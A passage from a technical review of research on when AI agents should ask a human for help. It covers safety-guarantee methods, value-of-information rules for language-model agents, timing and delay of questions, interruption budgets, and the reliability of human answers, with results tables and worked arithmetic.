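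3. A further training step passes high scores back to the states that lead up to the trouble, so that the agent can ask before it makes the mistake.
4. The agent asks when the score of its intended action is higher than 95% of the scores on its own past driving. It takes over again when its action is close enough to the expert's.

Cai and colleagues compared the methods after 2,000 steps that required the expert's involvement. On new roads, AIM's agent completed 82% of drives, almost as many as the expert it learned from (84%). Ensemble-DAgger and Thrifty-DAgger, in which the agent asks when uncertain, reached 60% and 58%. In a grid of four rooms with doors, AIM reached 63% and the other two reached 38% and 42%. AIM used about 400 expert steps there, while the others used 2,000. Without the third step, looking ahead, AIM's success on the roads dropped to 57%, so that step accounted for much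 of its advantage. The experts in these tests were trained programs that behaved consistently, and a person may step in less predictably.

AIM still doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. It learns from the difference between the agent's action and the expert's, so if the two prefer different doors into the same hall, that counts as a reason to ask. Its threshold is also relative. Some of the agent's past actions will always score in the top 5%, however good the agent has become, so a score above the threshold doesn't mean that the situation is worth an interruption.

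### Asking to keep a safety guarantee

A designer may prefer to fix the acceptable risk and let the agent ask as often as that requires. Under Brown and colleagues' stopping rule, for example, the agent keeps asking until its value-at-risk falls below a limit. KnowNo, a 2023 system by Ren and colleagues for robots that plan with a language model, uses conformal prediction. This statistical method turns a program's scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. The designer collects situations where the right action is known and uses them to set a cut-off score. In new situations of the same kind, the options above the cut-off include the right action at least, say, 95% of the time. The robot acts if only one option remains and asks if there are several.

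Pathak and Krishna note that this guarantees coverage but does not minimise cost. The guarantee also holds only on average across situations, so the 5% of misses could include every visit to the hospital forecourt. Every miss counts the same, whether the robot goes the wrong way round a fountain or into the path of an ambulance.

When a mistake is irreversible, even a very low error rate is too high if it never falls. A robot that has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster in each decision has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 (this report's arithmetic). Plaut, Zhu and Russell study this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In their model, each decision has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. It may ask a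 mentor what she would do, but only a limited number of times.

Their first result is that, without further assumptions, any agent either keeps asking about a constant share of its decisions or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Intuitively, if new situations can always differ from old ones in ways that matter, past answers do not ensure that the next decision is safe.

The positive result needs two assumptions. An answer must carry over to similar situations, so that what is safe on one icy path is nearly as safe on a similar one. The mentor's way of deciding must also be simple enough that an agent could learn it by standard methods if no mistake were fatal. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that shrinks both the share of decisions that need a question and the safety gap between agent and mentor towards zero as the number of decisions grows.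 In 2025 they extended the approach to any MDP, including those where some actions cannot be undone. In this setting, the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

These bounds describe long-run behavior, so a designer cannot use them to predict how many questions a robot will ask in its first month. They also measure safety relative to the mentor, so if the campus operator misjudges the ice, the robot may too.

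The price rule would also lead to frequent questions if a mistake were harmful enough. If a disaster is 20,000 times as bad as the burden of a question, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that a reliable answer would prevent the disaster is above 1 in 20,000. But the agent bases that probability on its own beliefs. If it has never considered that a frozen pond might lie under the snow, it assigns the danger a probability of zero, and the rule gives the question no value however large the loss. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm asks when no sufficiently similar situation supports the action it is about to take, so it can ask about dangers that the agent has not imagined. Chernova and Veloso's distance test works in a similar way. So although the confidence rule is a poor guide to which questions are valuable, unfamiliarity is still a good reason to ask when a mistake could be irreversible.

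### The price rule in language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model usually has no MDP or list of candidate reward functions. If a user writes "book a flight to London", the agent has to guess what she cares about. Two papers from 2026 apply the price rule to such agents by using the model to supply the missing probabilities.

In the method of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, the agent starts with a list of things the user might want and asks the language model for the probability of each. It also gets a handful of candidate questions, all with a small set of possible answers. For each question, the model predicts how the user would answer under each possibility and then re-estimates the probabilities as if it had heard each answer. If $b$ is the present belief, $b_y$ the belief after answer $y$, and $U(\theta,a)$ the value of action $a$ when the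 user wants $\theta$, the question's value is

$$VoI(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q,b)\,\max_a E_{\theta\sim b_y}[U(\theta,a)] \;-\; \max_a E_{\theta\sim b}[U(\theta,a)]$$

The agent asks the best question if its value exceeds the cost of asking it, and otherwise acts. This is the EMG rule, except that the second term uses the old belief. Both versions have the same average if the agent's predictions are consistent (see the section on scoring questions), but a language model that re-estimates its probabilities from scratch may make inconsistent predictions.

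One of Dong and colleagues' tests was a game of 20 questions with two levels of stakes. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. They compared their method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and stopping at a confidence threshold. They tried nine settings for the baselines and compared their own method, which needs no tuning, with the best setting at each price. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

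| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The method won at the three lower penalties for asking and lost at the two higher ones. At a penalty of 0.20, the agent would have done better if it had never asked. An agent that correctly estimated the gains from asking would not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so this agent's estimates must have been too high. The size of the method's advantage is uncertain because an appendix gives 7.38 instead of 8.64 for the same model and penalty.

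With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Always asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher, at 14.40, because a question is nearly always worth asking when the penalty is this low. At a penalty of 0.05, the method scored highest, with 9.07 against 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions. Dong and colleagues also tested the method on choosing flights and shopping online, and report that it matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions overall.

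One pair of dialogues shows why stakes matter in deciding when to stop asking. A model diagnosing a patient reached 90% confidence after nine questions, when the threshold method would have stopped with the wrong disease. Because a correct diagnosis was worth 10, the value-of-information method continued to question 13 and got it right. In the animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions with the right answer, at 55% stated confidence, while the threshold method continued to question 17.

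### When the user can correct the agent

Dong and colleagues assume that the conversation ends when the agent acts, but in practice the user can often correct the agent afterwards by saying "no, the other one". *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes the possibility of such corrections in its method, REVOIR.

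In an example invented for this report, the campus robot has a parcel for "the science building", and either of two buildings is equally likely to be the right one. A correct delivery earns 10 points and a question loses 1, so asking is worth 9. If the robot can't fix a wrong delivery, acting is worth 5 and it should ask. If someone at the door can redirect it and the detour loses 1 point, acting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, and it should go without asking. If the detour loses 3 points, acting is worth 8.5 and it should ask. As in the tree, EMG would overvalue the question here because the robot will get the information anyway.

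To estimate these values, REVOIR has a language model do the following in its question-answering tests:

1. Propose five hypotheses about what the user means and score from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
2. Suggest five questions, and simulate the user's answer to each question under each hypothesis.
3. Update the hypotheses after each simulated answer, produce a new response and grade it.
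4. If corrections are possible, simulate those too, and add the value of responding again to the value of acting now.

REVOIR asks only if the value of its best question, minus the burden of reading and answering it, is greater than the value of acting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measure the burden of a message by its length, and count no burden up to a word limit that the user chooses.

They tested this on ambiguous questions, using a language model to simulate the user. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the conversation ended with the agent's answer. Correctness ranges from 0 to 1.

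| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, tight word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, generous word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, best setting | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| Ask until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Best of 20 reasoning samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |

REVOIR did slightly better than the methods based on uncertainty. Choosing among 20 samples of ordinary reasoning did better still, but took more computation. REVOIR's advantage is clearer in the number of questions. When the user could correct the agent, REVOIR scored 0.57 with a total of 3.6 questions and corrections, while the information-gain method needed 6.9 to score 0.58. REVOIR was the only method that needed less of the user's help once corrections were possible. With a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini,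 the agent asked very few questions when it used ordinary reasoning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made it ask even fewer, but didn't make it better at judging when to ask.

The gains were larger in a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to cook for a user with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for the types of user in those examples and 56% for new types. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions in this kitchen satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR. But the penalty per question was only 0.0005, so this test measured how well REVOIR chose its questions more than how well it weighed them against the penalty.

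The users in these tests were simulated too. People checked 89 of the simulator's decisions about whether to accept an answer to an ambiguous question, and agreed with 72 of them.

### Whether a model's stated probabilities are good enough

All these calculations depend on probabilities that come from the language model, and the most direct evidence suggests that these are unreliable. Pathak and Krishna showed pictures of failed attempts to six open models that can read images. Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every dropped object. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time, even when its answer was that nobody could determine the cause. The models' answers also depended more on the layout of the question than on the evidence. In half of the cases checked, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the start cut refusals from 78–100% to 0–6%.

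The models also failed to weigh the penalty for asking a question when they were told what it was. Pathak and Krishna stated the penalty and raised it from 1 to 10. Three models asked every time, whatever the penalty, and Llama asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even when the penalty was low. When the prompt stated the rule for when to ask and the threshold, Cosmos-Reason2 asked in only 11% of cases, because it applied the rule to its own confidence, which was always 100.

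An error in the estimated probability matters less when the case is far from the threshold. These models diagnosed dropped objects correctly about 32% of the time. If asking a question carries a penalty of 3 and the threshold for acting is 59%, a robot that estimates its accuracy at 50% still correctly asks. A robot that estimates its accuracy at 100% acts, with an expected penalty of 7.8 instead of 5.5 (this reference's own calculation). The rule can therefore tolerate rough probabilities when the choice is clear, but not constant overconfidence.

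The probabilities in the other two papers are better but still rough. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated on animals and less so on diseases. REVOIR's rescaled scores are not really probabilities. If the model scores one hypothesis 10 and the other four 1 each, rescaling gives the favourite a probability of 71% (this reference's arithmetic), even if the model's confidence in it is close to 100%. This would tend to make REVOIR ask too many questions.

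Pathak and Krishna recommend using measured accuracy instead. Before the robot enters service, the designer stages failures of each type, counts how often the robot diagnoses them correctly and puts that figure into the formula. They used 25 failures per type, which left an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points. This method gives a sound default for each type of failure, but it can't identify which individual failures the agent should ask about. For that, the agent needs a signal that varies with its mistakes. One candidate is the probabilities that a model assigns to its output words. For Pixtral, one of the six models, using these probabilities to decide when to ask achieved 56% of the benefit of asking exactly when the diagnosis was wrong, while using its stated confidence achieved none. No signal from the other models that Pathak and Krishna compared in this way achieved more than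 8%.

The six models were fairly small, and Dong and colleagues' models date from 2025, so the strongest models of 2026 may estimate their own accuracy better. Even then, ordinary code can compare the value of asking with the penalty for asking, as in both value-of-information methods, so that the agent does not also depend on the model to follow the rule.

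## Timing, delay and limited human attention

The price rule compares a question's expected gain with its cost, but the gain changes as the agent moves. In the earlier delivery example, an answer about the grass was worth at most 0.86. Suppose now that a barrier diverts the robot on half its trips, so it reaches the lawn only half the time. At the depot, the answer is worth 0.43. At the edge of the lawn, it is worth 0.86, and once the robot has crossed, it is worth nothing for this delivery. If a message costs the operator 0.5, the robot should ask at the edge of the lawn and at no other point. (These figures ignore discounting on the way to the lawn and are this reference's own.)

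### Waiting until an answer would change the next action

In 2010, Cohn and colleagues proposed a simple heuristic for deciding when to ask, called Ask When Impacts Next Action (AWINA). Before asking, the agent works out its best policy for each possible answer. If all these policies begin with the same action, it takes that action and reconsiders in the next state. It asks only if an answer would change its next action.

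If answers arrive at once, the agent loses nothing by this kind of waiting, because it can ask the same question one step later and still behave exactly as it would have. By then it may also know that another question matters more. In the two-move "tree" world, for example, an agent that must ask before it starts asks about one of two middle states, a state it expects to reach only half the time. If it moves first, it can ask about the state it has reached.

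Cohn and colleagues tested the heuristic in their nine-cell grid, where the agent could ask one question. They also tried an agent that asked with probability one half at each step. The table shows how much the answer improved the agent's result.

| Kind of question | Ask before moving | Wait until it matters | Ask at a random time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 0.715 | 0.869 | 0.750 |
| Rewards | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.18 |

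For transition questions, waiting raised the value by about 22%, and even random waiting helped a little. Moves in the grid sometimes go wrong, so the agent cannot tell at the start which penalty cells it will stray towards. Before setting out, its best question is about an action in the centre cell, which it may not reach. If it waits, it can ask about the danger nearby.

Every route to the goal passes through at least one of two cells, and the best reward question is about one of them. The agent can choose which cell to pass through, so the answer affects where it should head first. AWINA therefore gains little by delaying this question, and random delay does harm because the agent may commit to a route before it learns the answer.

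Cohn and colleagues point out that a price per question can also produce a delay, as in the example of the barrier.

### Planning for a late answer

The campus operator may be helping another robot when a message arrives. She has to finish or set aside that work, understand the question and decide on an answer. If she takes two minutes, a robot that asks at the edge of the lawn must either wait there or choose a route without her.

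Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, have the agent choose its question together with its behaviour while it waits. The two choices depend on each other because the value of an answer depends on where the agent is when it arrives. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until the answer arrives, which may be random, and $\pi$ the agent's temporary policy until then. If the agent asks question $q$ in state $s$, it can expect

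$$Q(s,q,\pi) = -C(q) + E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^{t}\bar R(s_t,a_t)\right] + E\left[\gamma^{\tau}\,W_q(s_\tau)\right]$$

The first term is the cost of the question. The second is the reward the agent collects while it waits, where $\bar R$ is the mean reward function under its current belief. In the third, $W_q(s_\tau)$ is the value of being in state $s_\tau$ and knowing the answer, averaged over the possible answers.

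Their algorithm, Joint Query and Transient Policy (JQTP), works as follows:

1. For each question, compute $W_q$ for every state the agent could be in when the answer arrives.
2. Treat $W_q$ as a final payment on arrival of the answer, and find the temporary policy that earns the most in total.
3. Ask the question with the highest total and follow its temporary policy.
4. When the answer arrives, update the belief and start again.

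Like EMG, the method assumes that no further question will follow. With this method, the campus robot might ask about a lawn five minutes ahead and guess about the one it will reach in thirty seconds. Or the robot might ask about the nearer lawn and deliver a parcel next door while it waits for the answer.

Cohn and colleagues tested JQTP on an agent that built a machine from three components, each of which could be one of three types. Selecting a component took one step and assigning its type took another, and the agent could not undo an assignment. Every step before completion carried a penalty of 0.2. The agent could ask one question about which type the user would choose for a component. Asking carried no penalty of its own, but the reply took two steps.

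In 180 trials, JQTP did best. It asked about a component it was unsure of and assigned more certain ones while it waited for the reply. The second-best agent kept to its original order of work and chose the best question for that order. It sometimes had to skip the most useful question because the reply would have come after it had assigned the component in question.

An agent that always stood still until the reply came did worst, even worse than one that never asked, because waiting lost more reward than the answer gained. With a discount factor of 0.9, two idle steps add penalties of 0.2 and 0.18 after discounting and reduce the value of everything afterwards by 19% (this reference's own arithmetic).

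As with EMG, the agent must compute a separate plan for every possible answer. To reduce this work, Cohn and colleagues grouped beliefs with similar mean reward functions. If two such functions never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, their optimal values differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With 20 groups in place of 382 separate beliefs, the agent did nearly as well with about 30% of the computing time.

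The formula allows for random delays, but the experiment used a fixed delay that was known to the agent. An operator who sometimes replies in ten seconds and sometimes in an hour would be a harder test.

### How fast clarifications lose value in long tasks

Both methods assume that the agent can work out how each answer would change its plan. But an agent built on a language model may not notice that information is missing until it has done much of the task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of timing from the agent's skill at asking by giving agents the missing information at set points, whether or not they asked for it.

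The study used 84 tasks whose instructions lacked the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or the context. The tasks came from three existing test sets covering software tool use, office work on a simulated company's systems, and code repair. The study tested four language models, one of them only on the tool tasks.

Each agent received the missing information at the start, never, or after taking 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it usually needed with full instructions. The message was worded like an afterthought from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." Every agent had three attempts under each condition, and the table shows the share of cases where at least one attempt succeeded.

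| Tasks and missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Tools, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Code, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Code, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Code, constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

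Information about the goal lost the most value, and most of the loss came early. In the tool tasks, receiving it 10% of the way through raised success by 0.38 compared with never receiving it, but receiving it at 30% raised success by only 0.10. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to commitment. In their account, if $C(t)$ is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information, a clarification at time $t$ can be worth at most $1-C(t)$ of its original value. In one task, agents that did not know the user wanted a spreadsheet format began building output in another format. When told at the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

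An agent can often find a missing input itself, for instance by searching a database for the right table. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a task. In the tool tasks, however, its benefit fell from 0.13 at 10% to 0.03 at 30%, so it lost about three quarters of its value in the same interval as goal information did (this reference's own calculation). Its benefit then held steady until 50%, while that of goal information dropped further. The difference between input and goal information is therefore smaller than the conclusion suggests.

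They also state that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no clarification. The code tasks contradict this, since even information provided at the 90% point raised success well above the level without it. In the tool tasks, late information about the goal made almost no difference. Late information about an input lowered the score from 0.33 to 0.25, but with 28 cases, that is a difference of only about two cases.

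The other results provide little evidence about timing. In the office tasks, agents succeeded in at most 29% of cases even with full instructions, and the timing of goal information had no reliable effect. In the tool tasks, constraints made no difference even when the agent had them from the start, and there were too few cases of missing context to judge.

Late clarifications also waste work. In the code tasks, the number of earlier actions that did not appear in runs with full instructions rose from 0.7 for a clarification at 10% to 10.4 at 90%. The agent may have learned something useful from some of these actions, so the count is an upper limit on the waste.

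In a separate test, three of the models could ask a simulated user for information themselves. Their prompt included a note that information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues judge that these questions came too late to supply missing information about the goal. But the sessions used office tasks, where they had found no clear benefit from early information about the goal, so their judgement assumes that the pattern from the tool tasks also applies to office tasks.

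### Several agents and one person

Agents also have to compete with each other for a supervisor's attention. While the campus operator answers one robot, the others wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation for agents that can look for missing information themselves. For instance, the campus robot might search its operator's old instructions for a remark about lawns.

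Each task has its own agent, which can search, ask, or continue with work that does not depend on the missing information. The person is available in each period with probability $a$ and can answer one question at a time. The model has four costs:

- a delay cost $w$ for every period in which a task is unfinished
- a search cost $c$ for every search
- a submission fee $\kappa$ for every question sent, because the notification interrupts the person
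- an answering fee $\eta$ for every question she answers, to reflect her time

An agent can keep searching for information after asking a human for it. If it finds the information before the human answers, it withdraws the question and pays only the submission fee.

Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain the information, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if they do. After $k$ failed searches, the next succeeds with probability

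$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

Each failure makes it less likely that the information is there at all. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left can follow two thresholds. It searches until it has failed a certain number of times and then asks. After asking, it searches again whenever the person is unavailable, as long as

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

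Once the agent has asked, a successful search saves the answering fee and an expected wait of $1/a$ periods, but not the submission fee, which the agent has already paid. The two thresholds can therefore differ. In the paper's example, $w$ and $\eta$ are 1, $a$ and $\alpha$ are 0.5, $c$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.6. An agent that has asked stops searching after five failures in total. An agent that has not yet asked should do so at once, and search while it waits, if the submission fee is 1.5 or less. It should ask after one failure if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and only after six if it is 60.

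Having other useful work can make it more attractive for an agent to ask early, because it can do that work while the person replies, whereas searching would take time away from it. In another of their examples, an agent with no other work searches first and needs an answer from the person half the time. With one unit of other work, it asks immediately and needs an answer 75% of the time. Each policy is the best for its situation, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention.

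When there are several tasks, no method that scores each one separately can always pick the right question to answer first. Wang and colleagues show this with an urgent task A, whose information is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose information probably is not. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A's question first. If a third task C needs her in any case, she should answer B's question while an agent searches the records for A. That search will probably succeed, which leaves her free for C.

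To handle such cases, they estimate how much each pair of tasks costs the other by sharing a person. They solve every task alone and every pair together, and take the difference:

$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$$

Here $V_i$ is the lowest expected cost of task $i$ when it has a person to itself, and $V_{ij}$ is the lowest expected cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ when they share one person. Sharing therefore adds $V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$. If neither agent can search successfully and neither has other work, this difference is the smaller delay cost divided by $a$, the fraction of time the person is available. For example, the difference is 2 when two waiting tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time. The policy estimates each plan's total cost by adding these differences to the single-task costs, and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

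In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible one. A version that ignored the sharing cost 1.24% more, and agents that always asked cost 30.9% more. The policy's advantage over the version that ignored sharing grew with the number of tasks, from 2.3% with four to 12.1% with 48.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model carry out purchasing tasks under these policies. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, taking into account that the person was shared saved 11.2% on average. The standard deviation was 27.2% across only ten sets of tasks, though the predicted saving was similar, at 9.4%. When the person was always available, there was little or nothing to save.

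These tests used a script that always answered correctly in place of a person, and Wang and colleagues chose all the fees. The thresholds show how a submission fee should change an agent's behaviour, but a designer would still have to find out whether an operator's fee is nearer 1.5 or 60. The policy also requires an estimate of how often the operator is available. When that estimate was 0.2 too low, the policy did slightly worse on average than the simpler version that ignored the sharing.

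### Interruption budgets

A designer who cannot quantify the value of a person's attention can instead limit how much of it an agent uses. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) give an agent an interruption budget, a limit on the number of optional questions it may ask in one task. Questions required by the service's rules, such as checks of a customer's identity, do not count toward the limit.

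They measure the burden on the user separately, because two agents that ask equally often can differ in what they demand. A question costs

$$1 + \left(1-\frac{r}{20}\right) + \left(1-\frac{v}{10}\right)$$

where $r$ is a score out of 20 for how easy it is to read and answer, and $v$ a score out of 10 for how worthwhile it is to ask. A question scores low on $v$ if the user has already given the answer, the agent could look it up, or the task does not need it. A clear and useful question with scores of 16 and 8 costs 1.4 units, and the worst possible question costs 3. A language model assigns the scores without seeing the reply.

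Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on customer service and online shopping tasks, with another model simulating the user. Without a limit, the agents averaged a task reward of 49.4 out of 100.

| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Reward points lost | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

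The last column compares each agent with one that could not ask questions. Results look worse by this measure than by total reward, because agents earned much of their reward without asking. Even a single question preserved 86% of the total reward. Questions beyond the third earned about 1.8 reward points per unit of attention, about half the average of 3.5, so a limit of three is worthwhile for users who would give up more than about two points to save one unit. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without a hard limit, reduced the attention used by only 16%.

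The best limit on questions depends on how well a model asks them. On telephone and internet problems with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When each unit of attention used deducted three points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

An agent that stays within its budget can still waste questions. Zhang and colleagues had the model check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said, and block or rewrite it if necessary. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, the check removed good questions as well as bad ones, and the agent earned less reward than one that used the same amount of attention with no check.

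They also tried a gate adapted from the value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues. Under the same budget, it earned 4.6 fewer reward points than having no gate when both used the same amount of attention. However, their version scored a question by how much it would raise the agent's confidence in its best guess about the user, and ignored how much a wrong guess would matter. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that score and the estimates behind it, more than the general approach of weighing a question's benefits against its demands on attention.

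Zhang and colleagues fixed the weights in the cost formula in advance but checked the resulting ranking against human judgement. Two annotators read 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the answers where they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher calculated cost more tiring. The worthwhileness score alone matched their choices about as often, at 73.6%, while question length did little better than chance. The annotators were judging transcripts of other conversations, so their answers support the order of the costs but don't show how much time or effort a unit of cost represents.

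### Attention before the question

A limit on questions doesn't account for the time a person spends watching in case the agent needs her. Amir, Kamar and colleagues studied this burden in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), using one program to teach another to play Pac-Man. The teacher could give only a limited amount of advice. The student learned much faster when the teacher watched all the time and corrected mistakes in important states, where a wrong move has serious consequences, than with any other method they first tried. But this required the teacher to look at 72,382 states.

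In the joint method, the student asks for the teacher's attention when it thinks a state is important, and the teacher then decides whether advice is needed. The student learned about as well as when the teacher watched constantly, and the teacher looked at 64,711 states, 11% fewer. But training took longer, so the teacher had to remain on call for 140 games instead of either 50 or 90 (the paper gives both figures for constant watching).

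Which of these matters more depends on the setting. A driver is in the car anyway and benefits from having to look up less often. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot would rather finish early. The campus operator is at her desk all day, so her case is more like the driver's.

A student that called the teacher when it was uncertain which move was best did worse than one that called at random, and it took more of the teacher's attention. Its estimates for the possible moves were often close because the choice made little difference, so the teacher usually looked and decided not to advise. Active Sampling has the same weakness, but here the teacher spends time looking as well as answering.

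### Measured costs of interruption

Amir and colleagues measured how much of the supervisor's attention was used, but their supervisor was a computer program with no other work to interrupt. The penalties for asking in the planning methods and in Wang and colleagues' model are also assumptions. Most evidence about how interruptions affect people comes from research on office work.

In an experiment reported in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that people completed interrupted tasks in less time than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. Participants compensated for the interruptions by working faster, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. The context of the interruption made no difference. If a designer based the submission fee only on the minutes an operator loses, the fee could therefore be zero or negative even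 when the robots' queries exhaust the operator. The fee should also include reported stress and effort, particularly if a tired operator gives worse answers.

Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found that only about a quarter of email notifications made people switch to their email at once. Participants knew that notifications distracted them but valued knowing what had arrived. When they turned notifications off, some checked their email less often and others checked it more. A robot that holds back its questions could have the same mixed effect, since an operator who hears nothing may start checking whether it is stuck.

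## How reliable the human's answers are

Most of the results so far assume an operator who is always right, or who makes mistakes in the way that the exponential answer model predicts. Real people give wrong answers for at least four reasons, and the model suits some of them much better than others. (All calculations for the campus robot in this section are this reference's own.)

The operator may press "lawn" when she means "path". The model allows for such slips but makes them rarer as the stakes rise, so no single α fits an operator who slips equally often everywhere. If she presses the wrong key one time in ten at the fountain (junction A), where a mistake loses 1, her α is 2.2. With the same α, she would practically never slip at the hospital forecourt (junction B), where a mistake loses 20. An α of 0.11 would give one slip in ten at the forecourt but make her answers about the fountain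 almost random.

The supervisor may also have a systematic bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, but a supervisor who always overrates the danger of wet grass gives the same wrong answer every time, and the model counts each repetition as new evidence.

If the human lacks expertise, she may guess, which a low α describes well, or she may be confidently wrong, which has the same effect as a bias. A new deputy might know all about the lawns and nothing about ambulances, so her α would have to differ between questions.

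Finally, the supervisor may approve whatever the robot proposes without looking. Her approval is then equally likely under every candidate reward function, so the robot should learn nothing from it. Setting α to 0 does not describe this behavior, because it would mean that she refuses half the proposals.

### Mistaken answers at the two junctions

Suppose the operator names the wrong turn with the same probability at both junctions. As before, the robot has no idea which side of the fountain she prefers and is 90% sure she wants it to go left at the forecourt.

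| Her accuracy | Value of asking at A | Value of asking at B | Belief that right is correct at B after she says "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 95% | 0.45 | 1 | 68% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0 | 50% |

At the forecourt, only the answer "right" can change the robot's plan. If $q$ is her accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right is correct} \mid \text{"right"}) = \frac{0.1\,q}{0.1\,q + 0.9\,(1-q)}$$

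At 90% accuracy, both terms in the denominator are 0.09, so a surprising answer is as likely to be a mistake as a correction. The robot then does no better by switching than by keeping to its plan. Below about 92% accuracy, the robot should ask about the fountain, even though the stakes there are a twentieth as high.

Information gain does not reveal this, since the forecourt question still provides 0.21 bits at 90% accuracy.

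Asking the human twice can help if her errors are independent. Two answers of "right" then raise the robot's belief that right is correct to 90%, and the pair of questions is worth 1.44. If she is biased or misinformed, she will repeat her first answer, so the second question is worth nothing and the robot would do better to ask someone else.

An accuracy of 90% may be optimistic for some kinds of question. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) notes that in three projects that trained language models on human feedback, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If two people are equally accurate and make independent mistakes on a two-way choice, these rates imply an accuracy of 87% to 76% (again this reference's own arithmetic). Some of the disagreement may reflect different tastes, though, rather than mistakes.

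### Critiques with wrong labels

In one test of ARC, on 100 grids with 16 features, Cui and Niekum made 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels wrong and kept α at 100. They then repeated the 40% case with α at 10, 20 and 50. They conclude that a lower α can improve ARC's performance when labels are noisy, but they plot the results without stating the size of the effects.

This would be expected under the answer model. If one of two actions is better by 0.1, an agent with α = 100 expects the human to choose wrongly about once in 22,000 answers, while one with α = 10 expects it 27% of the time (this reference's own calculation). Neither value of α describes an operator who is wrong 40% of the time regardless of how much better one action is.

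Lowering α is also a crude remedy in ARC, because it makes the agent expect more "bad" labels, as the section on critiques explained. An explicit error rate would avoid this. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the operator gives the wrong label and $p$ is the probability that an accurate operator would say "good", then

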